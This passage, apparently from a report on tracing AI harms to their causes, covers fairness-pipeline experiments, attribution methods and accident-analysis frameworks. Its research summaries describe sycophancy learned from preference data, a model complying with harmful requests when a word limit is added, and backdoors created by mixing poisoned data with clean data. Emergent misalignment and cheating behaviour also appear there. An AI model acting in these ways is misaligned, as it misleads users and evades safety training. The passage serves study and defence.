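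Simson and colleagues were surprised that the split mattered so much. It may do so because it determines who is in the test set, and so affects the measurement as well as the model. They also evaluated each finished model in 28 ways, for example by merging all minority groups or by testing only on people from Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score changed by at least 0.9 between the most and least favourable evaluations. They warn that a developer could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair. An investigator who compares two versions of a pipeline has to choose one evaluation in advance and use it for both, or the difference may come from the test.

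The split's 37.5% share of variance is an average over a grid that counts every option equally, including options few developers would choose, so it does not mean that the split caused 37.5% of the unfairness in any particular model. The share also depends on which options the researchers listed. If they had allowed only one cutoff, the cutoff's share would have been zero. Van Rijn and Hutter add that a setting can have a large share even when the same value nearly always works best.

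To explain a particular harm, it makes more sense to compare the model that caused it with models that differ from it in one decision. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) base a more general method, DECIDE, on such comparisons. Analysts often estimate the importance of decisions by fitting a second model to the scores, but Rewolinski and colleagues found that these fitted models often match the scores poorly. DECIDE uses the scores directly. For each decision, it groups the runs that are identical in every other respect and measures how widely the results in each group spread. The average spread shows how much the decision usually matters. The largest spread can reveal a decision that is harmless on average but dangerous in rare combinations, which may matter more to someone investigating a single accident.

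All versions of this analysis vary only the decisions that someone has listed. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to computational social science, found that researchers often leave decisions to software defaults without saying so, such as how fast a model learns and what to do when training fails to settle on a result. If such a default contributes to a harm, a software developer who has never heard of the project may have chosen it.

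AI agents that write pipelines may make unstated decisions more common. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) reports an exploratory study in which agent-built pipelines were less accurate and less fair than expert designs. The pipelines also varied substantially, and asking the agents for fairer ones did not reliably help. An investigator would need the exact code the agent wrote, because a new request could produce a different pipeline.

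### Removing one preparation step

Removing one step at a time requires far fewer runs than a full multiverse. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) did this for 69 data-preparation steps in 37 pipelines that programmers had published or earlier researchers had studied. For each step, they trained the pipeline with and without it on the same training data and compared the two models' predictions for the same people. Since training involves chance, they repeated each comparison ten times. A pipeline cannot run without a step that turns categories into numbers, so they replaced those steps with a standard alternative instead of removing them.

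One of their measures counts the people in each group whose prediction the step changed:

effect = (*G*<sub>u</sub> − *L*<sub>u</sub>) / *n*<sub>u</sub> − (*G*<sub>p</sub> − *L*<sub>p</sub>) / *n*<sub>p</sub>

*G* is the number of people who gained a favourable prediction because of the step, *L* is the number who lost one, and *n* is the size of the group. The subscripts stand for the unprivileged and privileged groups. A positive result means that the step favoured the unprivileged group.

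In a pipeline for judging credit risk, a step that kept only the most predictive inputs moved 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men from "good" to "bad" credit, so on its own it favoured women. But without the pipeline's two preparation steps, the model gave favourable predictions to men more often than to women, by 11.7 percentage points. With both steps, it favoured women by 0.5 points. A team that removed the input-selection step because it looked biased could have made the whole system less fair.

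The same step can also have opposite effects in different pipelines. Rescaling the numerical inputs favoured one sex when the credit model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other sex when it classified people by their nearest neighbours in the data. Biswas and Rajan did find some broader patterns. For example, deleting every record with a missing value tended to introduce bias, while filling in the missing values was fairer.

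Removing a step can also provide evidence against a plausible suspicion that the step causes unfairness. Other researchers had noticed that a filter in a well-known analysis of COMPAS data deleted a larger share of men than of women. Biswas and Rajan removed the filter and found that every fairness measure changed by less than 0.005. However, they measured fairness by race on this dataset, so their result may not settle whether the filter affected men and women differently.

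### Two fair decisions with an unfair result

People often face several decisions in a row, and a different organisation may control each one. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studies a company that first decides whom to interview and then whom to hire. It examines how fairness at each stage contributes to fairness at the end.

Let *r*₁ be a qualified minority applicant's chance of an interview divided by a qualified majority applicant's chance. Let *r*₂ be the same ratio for being hired after an interview. If "qualified" means suitable for the job at both stages, and the company hires only people it has interviewed, the ratio for the whole process is *r*₁ × *r*₂. If qualified minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview but only a third as likely to be hired afterwards, this ratio is 1, so qualified applicants from both groups are equally likely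 to be hired.

The result depends on both stages using the same standard. Suppose 100 men and 100 women who could do a job well apply for it. Eighty of the men and 40 of the women have polished résumés, perhaps because more of the men received advice on writing one. The screening software selects everyone with a polished résumé. The interviewers then hire half the men and half the women they see, or 40 men and 20 women. Each stage treats men and women equally by its own standard, but a capable woman is half as likely as a capable man to get the job.

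An auditor who checked either stage by its own standard would find nothing wrong. The problem arises because having a good résumé is different from being good at the job, and an investigator would discover this only by following capable applicants through to the final decision. The interviewers may also be unable to correct the problem. Bower and colleagues point out that if only one or two minority applicants reach the interview, even hiring all of them may not make the outcome fair.

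### Dividing ten points between two changes

Interactions also make it hard to say how much of a harm each change caused. Suppose a screening model's error rate is 2 percentage points higher for women than for men. The developers release an update with a new data filter (change A) and a new training label (change B), and the gap rises to 12 points. To find out why, they build all four versions of the model: with neither change, with only A, with only B, and with both.

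| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2 | 4 |
| With A | 3 | 12 |

The total rise is 10 points. A alone adds 1 point and B alone adds 2, so the remaining 7 come from an interaction that appears only when both changes are present. Removing A from the released version lowers the gap by 8 points, from 12 to 4, and removing B lowers it by 9, from 12 to 3. These reductions add up to 17 points because each includes the 7-point interaction. OpenAI may have faced a similar problem with the combined changes that led its GPT-4o model to flatter users.

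Engineers who only want to repair the model do not need to divide the 10 points between the two changes. If they can remove only one, removing B helps most. But a company that wants to split the cost of compensation between the teams that made the changes needs shares that add up to 10.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, can be used to calculate such shares. The analyst adds the changes one at a time, records the increase that each one produces, and averages each change's increases over all possible orders. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) describes how researchers use this method to divide credit for a model's performance among its settings.

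- If A comes first, it raises the gap from 2 to 3 and B then raises it from 3 to 12. A gets 1 point and B gets 9.
- If B comes first, it raises the gap from 2 to 4 and A then raises it from 4 to 12. B gets 2 points and A gets 8.

The average is (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 points for A and (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5 points for B. With two changes, each average equals the change's separate effect plus half of the interaction, which is 1 + 3.5 for A and 2 + 3.5 for B.

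The Shapley value splits the interaction in half because it follows principles about fair division, not because the four measurements require it. The shares must add up to the whole, changes with identical effects must get equal shares, and a change that never makes a difference must get nothing. When the analyst adds two kinds of harm together, each change's share of the total must equal the sum of its shares of the two harms. These principles are reasonable, but people could choose others and divide the same 10 points differently.

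| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| In proportion to each change's separate effect | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| In proportion to the saving from removing each change | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Whole interaction to the later change, if B came later | 1 | 9 |

Running the pipeline again could not show which rule is correct, because they are all based on the same results from the four versions. The last rule might appeal to someone who thinks the team behind B should have tested its change in a system that already included A. Someone who thinks neither team could have foreseen the problem might prefer the Shapley value. The formula for variance shares gives yet another answer, assigning 32% to A, 48% to B and 20% to their interaction, which it does not divide between them.

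The Shapley value also depends on how the analyst counts changes. Suppose B consisted of two code edits, and neither had any effect without the other. If the analyst treats them as separate changes, there are three changes and six possible orders. A's share falls from 4.5 to 3.3 points, and each of the two edits also gets 3.3. The team behind B is then responsible for 6.7 points instead of 5.5, although the model and its errors are the same.

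### Cost, access and purpose

The number of model versions required doubles with every additional change, so ten changes require 1,024. A small random sample of the versions can identify the main decisions but not reliably rank the minor ones. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of their runs, about 614 models, the estimated shares had a correlation of 0.996 with the full results, though this figure mostly reflects the few large shares. The correlation fell to 0.53 when they compared only the ranking of the shares.

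Those were small models trained on survey data. Base training for the larger Olmo 3 language model took 47 days, so testing two changes to its pretraining data would take more than six months if the developers trained the four versions one after another. Repeating the runs to account for chance would add to that. Changes to later stages are quicker to test because developers can start from a saved intermediate version. For early stages, researchers have developed ways to estimate a step's effect without retraining.

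Access is often a greater obstacle than cost, since outsiders rarely have an algorithm's training data, objective and prediction method. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access, but even they had to build substitute models until the manufacturer cooperated.

Even with a company's cooperation, investigators may be able to change only some of the steps. Those who examined Upstart's lending model changed only its inputs. They rejected other methods from fairness research, partly because using race to adjust the model could have been illegal. Black and colleagues argue that searching at one point in the pipeline was probably slow and expensive, and that with better tools for examining the other stages, the investigators might have found an acceptable model sooner.

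Rerunning a pipeline on old records also can't show what would have happened to people if the model's outputs had been different. Obermeyer and colleagues could calculate which patients each model would have selected for extra care, but not how much healthier those patients would have become.

A system's purpose is the hardest thing to vary. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost with chronic conditions because the hospital had recorded both, but a label is only one way to express a purpose. They accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. By that aim, the original algorithm worked well for both groups. Training on another label shows which patients would benefit under a different aim, but it doesn't settle which aim the hospital should adopt. Some alternatives involve no model, such as offering extra nursing to every patient with uncontrolled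 diabetes, so changing the algorithm's code could not test them.

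## Tracing a trained model's behaviour to training stages and examples

A developer who saves copies of a model during training can often find out when a behaviour appeared without retraining. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this for a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked each saved copy 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then told it it was wrong. The copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time. This rose to 32% after preference tuning and stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

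This comparison shows that the behaviour appeared during preference tuning. It cannot show whether an earlier stage made the change possible, or how much of an early stage's effect survives later training. Retraining a large language model to answer these questions is very slow, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the effects from records of the original training run. Some methods estimate the effect of a whole stage, and others estimate the effect of single training examples.

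### The effect of skipping a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a finished model would behave if the updates from one stage had never happened. They define the stage's effect as

γ(*x*, *θ*<sub>*K*</sub>) − γ(*x*, *θ*<sub>*K*</sub>(0<sub>*S*</sub>))

Training consists of *K* small updates to the model's weights, each based on a batch of data, and *θ*<sub>*K*</sub> are the weights after the last update. *S* is the set of updates in the stage, and the zero in 0<sub>*S*</sub> means that those updates are switched off. So *θ*<sub>*K*</sub>(0<sub>*S*</sub>) are the weights the model would have had if training had skipped the stage but carried out all the other updates. The input *x* could be an online comment that the model has to classify, and γ measures how well the model does on it. For γ, Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability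 that the model assigns to the correct answer.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to the correct label for a comment, and would have assigned 75% without the second stage of training. The effect of that stage is ln 0.60 − ln 0.75 = −0.22, so the stage made the model worse on this comment. An investigator can also calculate the effect for a harmful answer, where a positive value means that the stage made that answer more likely.

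### Carrying one update forward

The first term is easy to measure because the finished model exists. Zhang and colleagues estimate the second term by considering the updates in the stage one at a time.

1. They record how far the update moved the weights, which they know exactly from the saved training records.
2. They calculate how each later update would have changed that difference. Every update depends on the weights at the time, so skipping an early one would have altered the later ones too.
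3. They multiply the difference that remains at the end of training by the sensitivity of γ to each weight, and add up the results.
4. They repeat this for every update in the stage and add the effects together.

The second step depends on the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight changes. For a model with a single weight and the simplest training method, a later update multiplies an existing difference by 1 − *ηH*, where *η* is the learning rate, or step size, and *H* is the curvature. The full method uses matrices instead of single numbers. It also accounts for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

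Let *η* be 0.1 and *H* be 2, so that each later update multiplies a difference in the weight by 0.8. A stage has two updates, which move the weight by 0.50 and 0.40, and the next stage has three more. The first update's effect passes through four later updates and shrinks to 0.50 × 0.8⁴ = 0.205. The second update's effect passes through three and shrinks to 0.40 × 0.8³, which is also 0.205. The stage's estimated effect on the final weight is the sum of the two, 0.41. If γ rises by 2 for each unit of weight, the stage's score is 0.82.

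The true answer in this example is 0.92. Without either update, the weight would have started the next stage 0.90 lower, and three updates would have reduced that gap to 0.46. The estimate is too low because it adds the effects of skipping each update while the other still takes place. If only the first were skipped, the second would have moved the weight by 0.50 instead of 0.40, making up some of the difference. This can't happen when both are skipped, so the sum misses the interaction between them, as it did for the data filter and the training label.

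Most of the method's computation depends only on the training run, so developers can do it once and store the result. For each new complaint, they need only the last multiplication and addition to score each stage on the input in question.

### Agreement with retraining

Zhang and colleagues tested their estimates on models small enough to retrain, including a network that recognises handwritten digits, another that recognises blond hair in celebrity photographs, and a 121-layer network for chest X-rays from three countries. They also fine-tuned a Gemma 3 language model to detect toxic comments. All the experiments ran on one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train Olmo 3.

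They retrained the model without each of three training stages in turn and compared the actual effects on a set of test inputs with the estimated effects. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figures in brackets are for an earlier method that adds up the effects of single examples and assumes a simpler training procedure.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
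| Celebrity photographs | 0.55 (0.44) | 0.70 (0.63) | 0.84 (0.42) |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 (0.78) | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.97 (0.85) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 (0.96) | 0.98 (0.95) | 0.74 (0.70) |

On the handwritten digits, the average correlation was 0.95, only slightly better than the earlier method's 0.94. These are good results, but they are better evidence of which inputs a stage affected most than of how large the effects were, because estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1.

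Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to find the source of a bias. In the comment data, remarks that mention race, gender or religion are more often toxic, so a model may learn to react to the mention itself. They divided training into ten stages and scored each one on how much it helped the model predict these mentions. Eight scores were positive and two were negative. Consistent with the scores, the model became worse at predicting the mentions when they retrained it without the three highest-scoring stages, and better when they skipped the two negative ones.

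### Where stage scores are weak

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of their estimates. The limit grows with the square of the size of the changes the stage made, and exponentially with the number of updates between the start of the stage and the end of training. Late stages and stable training runs should therefore give the most reliable scores. The limit is highest for language model pretraining, which comes first and changes the weights the most. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can work for very large models.

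The amount of computation required is another reason for doubt. A full calculation needs a matrix with twice as many rows and columns as the model has weights, or 4 trillion entries for a model with a million weights. Working layer by layer makes this manageable for small and medium-sized models. The developer must also have kept the weights, settings and internal state of the training program throughout the run. An outsider with only a few saved copies would have to reconstruct the rest.

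A more basic limitation is that skipping a stage doesn't show what would have happened if it had been done well. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a language model to screen résumés, using ratings that are biased against women. Without the fine-tuning, the model might not have this bias, but it might also be unable to apply the employer's requirements. The useful comparison is with a model fine-tuned on better ratings, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared models trained to predict cost with models trained to predict illness.

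The same limitation can hide an omission. If the vendor's safety training should have removed a bias but left it untouched, skipping that training would not change the bias, so the stage would score zero. A stage can also score very well overall because it did much more good than harm, even though a more careful team would have avoided the harm. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, since a stage may reflect many earlier choices about data, labelling and infrastructure.

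### From stages to single examples

Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a behaviour. Researchers judge these methods by comparing their estimates with what changes when an example is removed and the model is retrained. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that doing this for every example is infeasible. Most alternatives start from gradients.

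The gradient of an example lists how quickly the model's loss on that example rises as each weight increases. Training on the example moves the weights in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. If the gradient of an output points the same way as the gradient of a training example, training on the example also makes the output more likely. Gradient similarity measures this alignment by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the products.

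If a model has two weights and an output's gradient is (2, 1), a training example with gradient (3, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. An update on this example with a learning rate of 0.01 would lower the loss on the output by about 0.07. A negative score means training on the example makes the output less likely.

Influence functions add information about the rest of the training data. They estimate how the loss on the output would change if one example counted slightly more and training then settled on new weights. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, give the formula as

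influence = −*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(output) · ∇*L*(example)

Here ∇*L* is a gradient and *H* is the curvature of the loss for the whole training set. An additional example can move a weight much further where curvature is low than where it is high, because the other examples constrain the weight less. Dividing by the curvature accounts for this. The minus sign means that an example that lowers the loss has negative influence on it.

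If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, three training examples compare as follows. The last column omits the minus sign so that, in both columns, a higher number means more support for the output.

| Example | Gradient | Gradient similarity | Divided by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 7 | 1.6 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | (−2, 0) | −4 | −0.4 |

Gradient similarity ranks A well above B, but the adjustment puts B first. Methods also disagree in practice. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate text-comparison model or word overlap. Rankings from different types of method had little in common. Even gradient similarity and influence functions produced full rankings with almost no correlation, although each could usually predict which of two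 documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, so the method has to be chosen in advance, as with fairness tests.

Retraining a model without the passages that a method has identified can show whether they influenced the model's output. Berdoz and colleagues adjust a finished model slightly towards and away from a sentence it has written, then look for the training passages on which its loss changes most. To test this method, they trained a small language model on 2 million tokens of literary text, then retrained it without 20 to 100 passages that the method had linked to a sentence. The loss on that sentence rose more than when they removed passages chosen by three competing methods. This full test covered only four sentences. In a test on encyclopedia text that required less computation,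 keyword search was better at finding the single most influential passage.

### When removing examples works

Xiao and Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. After preference tuning, the open language model OLMo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused if they included an instruction about format. For example, it complied when a user asked for a message spreading lies about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but still refused the same request without the word limit.

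Xiao and Aranguri used the model's internal activity instead of gradients. They collected 150 prompts on which the behaviour had changed and averaged the difference in activity between the new response and the old one. This average was their probe, a single direction that represented the change. They calculated the difference in activity between the preferred and rejected responses in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused it.

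The researchers tested this explanation by changing the data and repeating the preference tuning. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, cut harmful responses by 63% without lowering the model's scores on three general tests. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top pairs cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and removing those written by the four worst models cut the harmful behaviour by 84%. The researchers therefore traced the behaviour to a training stage, then to a set of examples, and then to the models that wrote them.

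The method also cost less than the alternatives. Ranking the whole dataset took about $30 of computing time once the probe was ready, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having another language model judge each pair. *Concept Influence* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, helps explain why such a simple approach can work. It shows mathematically that methods of this kind approximate an influence function whose target is a concept, such as malice, instead of a single output. In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained on only the "safest" 5% of a real dataset was as capable as one trained on all of it and scored substantially lower for malicious responses.

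Attribution can also reveal side effects of training examples that are hard to see in their text. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied 200 fine-tuning pairs meant to teach a small language model which requests to refuse. They estimated how each pair would change the relationship between 75 internal features and the model's tendency to refuse. Many pairs mainly affected a feature they were not meant to change. Retraining without such pairs improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on the full set. However, the simplified model of refusal behind these estimates was right only 64% to 70% of the time, so the method is better at finding suspect examples than at explaining a particular refusal.

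### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder because the training examples are responses the model writes during training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether gradient methods could find the responses from which a model had learned a known behaviour. The resulting set of tests, BehaviorTrace, is public.

Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples first taught the model a weak association between the two. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The attribution methods had to find the responses that received this bonus.

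Retraining without such responses showed that they strengthened the behaviour. Nautiyal did this in a closely matched earlier experiment, where bonuses continued throughout training. When the rewarded responses were removed, the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference in any run.

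Ranking responses only by the size of their gradient, with no information about the behaviour, worked about as well as the targeted gradient methods. Between 38% and 42% of the responses the targeted methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with about 9% for a random choice. The size-only control reached 42%, 40% and 39% in the three runs, and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of them.

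This is because the training algorithm compares four responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if all four earn the same reward. Bonuses made the rewards differ, which produced larger gradients. The methods therefore found the steps in which the model learned something, but not the responses that taught it the word. Every response in a step also shared one combined gradient, so the methods could not distinguish them. Among the early steps that changed the model, no method did noticeably better than chance.

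Nautiyal next calculated a separate gradient for each response. The training logs did not contain the original text, so this test used new responses from a saved copy of the model. By then most of the model's responses contained the planted word, so responses without it were unusual. Each response's probability under the model identified the word at least as well as the gradient methods did. After Nautiyal adjusted for probability, gradient similarity ranked a response with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where 50% is chance. On a fresh set of responses from the second model, the 62% fell to 53%.

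More encouragingly, the gradient of the planted word alone, measured where the word occurred in real responses, pointed in a consistent direction in all three runs. The signal seems to get lost when the calculation includes the rest of a long response. Scoring individual words might therefore work better, at least for behaviours that depend on a few words. The experiment covered one small model and one training algorithm, so other systems may behave differently. Still, an auditor who saw only the comparison between 40% and 9% would probably have concluded that the method worked.

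### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In Nautiyal's experiment, a limited set of responses caused the behaviour, even though the gradient methods could not find them. Blank and colleagues found no such set when they looked for the source of Olmo 3's sycophancy, its tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure. They applied Goodfire's probe method to the preference data and removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs, but after retraining the model was almost as sycophantic as before.

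A reader would not recognise anything in the data as teaching sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs came from multi-turn conversations. A search for users correcting facts found 11 pairs, and the model did not abandon a right answer to please the user in any of them. Preferred responses were no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user's views.

The cause was the choice of models to write the responses. For almost half of the pairs, Olmo's developers took the preferred response from a large language model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model wrote better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as sycophantic. A model trained on these pairs alone gave up 35% of its correct answers. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the trained model gave up 0.6%.

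They then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of source models. The log ratio of the two sources' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy among the resulting models. The contrast between the responses was important, since supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as preference tuning did.

Each pair apparently contained a tiny part of the difference between the two source models. It took at least 75,000 pairs to make the model as sycophantic as the original, so developers could delete more than 70% of the dataset without solving the problem. No single example made a measurable difference, so removing examples one at a time would not identify any of them as a cause. The behaviour can still be traced to a task, because somebody chose the two source models and a different choice would have prevented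 it. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing sources with similar levels of sycophancy. Their evidence comes from models with 7 to 8 billion weights and a single kind of test, so larger models may become sycophantic in other ways too.

Other habits of Olmo models are similarly hard to remove. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports tests of attribution methods based on gradients, probes and language-model judges. For most behaviours, removing the examples these methods selected worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. The methods did work when the researchers mixed a known set of harmful examples into harmless data. Training only on coding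 problems also reproduced most of the general habits. Perhaps the model had already learned these habits at an earlier stage, and any assistant training was enough to bring them out.

### Looking for origins in pretraining

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the earlier origins of this behaviour. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They found features for villainous characters, manipulation and sarcasm that became more active after such fine-tuning.

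These features existed before the harmful fine-tuning and could cause misaligned answers without it. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened one feature in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, 62% of its answers became misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening certain features in misaligned models lowered the rate, in some cases to about 1%.

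To find where the features came from, the researchers ranked a million web pages by how strongly each one activated them. Many of the top pages were about villains, domination or abuse. But fine-tuning models on text from these pages made at most 4.6% of their answers misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs written by a language model on the same themes had a larger effect, making 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random pages.

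This makes it plausible that stories about villains contributed to the features, but does not prove it. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a similar public collection. Pages can also activate a feature without having helped to create it. The weak result for human-written text does not rule out a contribution from those pages, because pretraining on them is different from training a model to reproduce them in a short final round. A direct test would require removing such pages from the pretraining data and training the model again, which the researchers could not afford.

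### Data that is harmful only in combination

Even training a model on suspect data can fail to show that the data is harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little or no effect of their own can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, when mixed with clean examples. In one harmless demonstration, a model trained on the poisoned data alone never answered in German. After training on both poisoned and clean data, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. Longer training on the poisoned data alone did not create the backdoor.

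The same effect appeared with harmful behaviour, but it was weaker. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, and about 7% of its answers were misaligned when the trigger was present, much the same as before training. When the training data also included clean examples, the figure rose to about 16%. They also found the effect in a small image classifier, so it is not limited to language models.

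Both datasets are but-for causes of the German answers, since removing either one prevents them. Because the datasets interact, checking them separately can miss the fault. Suppose one company supplies the poisoned examples and another supplies the clean ones. Each could train a test model on its own data, find nothing wrong and pass the data on in good faith. The fault would appear only in the model of the developer who combined them, and only if that developer tested it with the trigger.

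## Accident investigation and the records it depends on

Retraining and data attribution can explain why a model behaves as it does, but a model's behaviour is only part of most accidents. A doctor may misread a correct warning, or a manager may buy software for a job it cannot do. Safety engineers dealt with similar human and organisational failures in plane crashes and industrial accidents long before AI. They trace an accident through an organisation by asking what each person or machine was meant to control, and why that control failed. Their answers depend on records, which are often private and sometimes gone within a month.

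### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of safety engineering treat an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human mistake. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents usually come from a combination of factors and can happen even when no component has failed. In one of their examples, Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, but nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

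Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed an alternative in 2004. She treats safety as a control problem and describes an organisation with the same few terms engineers use for a thermostat. A controller is a person, team or program that can constrain something else, called the controlled process. It constrains the process through control actions and learns about the results through feedback. It chooses its actions using a rule, called the control algorithm, and a process model, which is its picture of the controlled process. A human controller's process model is what that person believes about the process.

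Analysts draw these relationships in a diagram called the control structure, which places the controllers with the most authority at the top. Control actions run down the page and feedback runs up.

The hiring screen from earlier sections shows how control can be inadequate even when nothing is broken. A personnel manager controls the screen by setting the minimum score for an interview, and her feedback is reports on how well new employees perform. She learns nothing about the applicants the screen rejected, so she can believe for years that it picks the best people. She could get the missing feedback by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants and seeing how many were good.

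System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, uses the control structure to look for dangers before an accident happens. It has four steps.

1. The analysts list the losses that people want to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. A controller might fail to act, take the wrong action, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.
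4. They work out why a controller might do this. Its rule may be bad, its picture of the process may be wrong, or its feedback may be missing or misleading.

An investigator can follow the same diagram backwards from a harm that has happened. Leveson developed a companion method for this, Causal Analysis based on System Theory.

### One misdiagnosis with three possible origins

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) introduces PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), an adaptation of STPA. One of its case studies is an early-warning system that a Dutch hospital was developing to predict late-onset sepsis in premature babies. This dangerous infection develops after the first week of life, and its symptoms resemble those of other conditions. Laboratory tests are of limited use until the disease is advanced, so doctors often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion,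 which has its own risks for the baby.

The system was running in the background for research and doctors did not yet act on it, so the case study examines possible accidents rather than an actual one. Rismani and colleagues drew separate diagrams for data collection, model development and clinical use. They found nine unsafe control actions in data collection and twelve in each of the other two stages.

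In the diagram of clinical use, the doctor orders blood tests from the laboratory, makes the diagnosis and prescribes treatment. The warning system's position depends on hospital policy. If doctors can ignore its alarms, the alarms are feedback and the doctor stays at the top. If the hospital requires doctors to use the system, an alarm becomes a control action and the software sits above the doctor. An investigator would need to know which policy applied before criticising a doctor for following a false alarm.

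Suppose the system contributes to a misdiagnosis and a baby receives treatment too late. Rismani and colleagues describe three places where the inadequate control could have originated.

| Possible origin | What went wrong | Weakness in the control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | The training data left out a situation that occurs in this hospital | No feedback between the data team and the model team |
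| Model team | The model was poorly trained | An inadequate control algorithm |
| Clinician | The doctor did not understand the alert | A wrong process model |

One data hazard in the study shows how indirect such a link can be. The training data might include measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. It would do well on old records, which contain those measurements, but give little early warning on the ward, where nobody has taken them yet. Rismani and colleagues found that a data team could make this mistake by not asking doctors which variables to use.

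To tell the three origins apart, an investigator could run the same version of the model on the baby's readings and see whether and when it raised an alarm. If it raised one in time, the investigator would next examine how the doctor understood the alarm. If not, the investigator would have to examine the training data and the model team's choices, perhaps with the retraining methods described earlier.

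More than one answer may be right. A gap in the data might delay the alarm, and the doctor might wrongly take the absence of an alarm to mean the baby is well. A better model would have raised the alarm in time, and a doctor who understood the system's limits might have ordered a test without one. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this danger, because it arises between the model and the person using it.

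However, the control structure, like a stage label, supplies only hypotheses. It cannot establish that the data team's omission changed the outcome for this baby.

### How far PHASE has been tested

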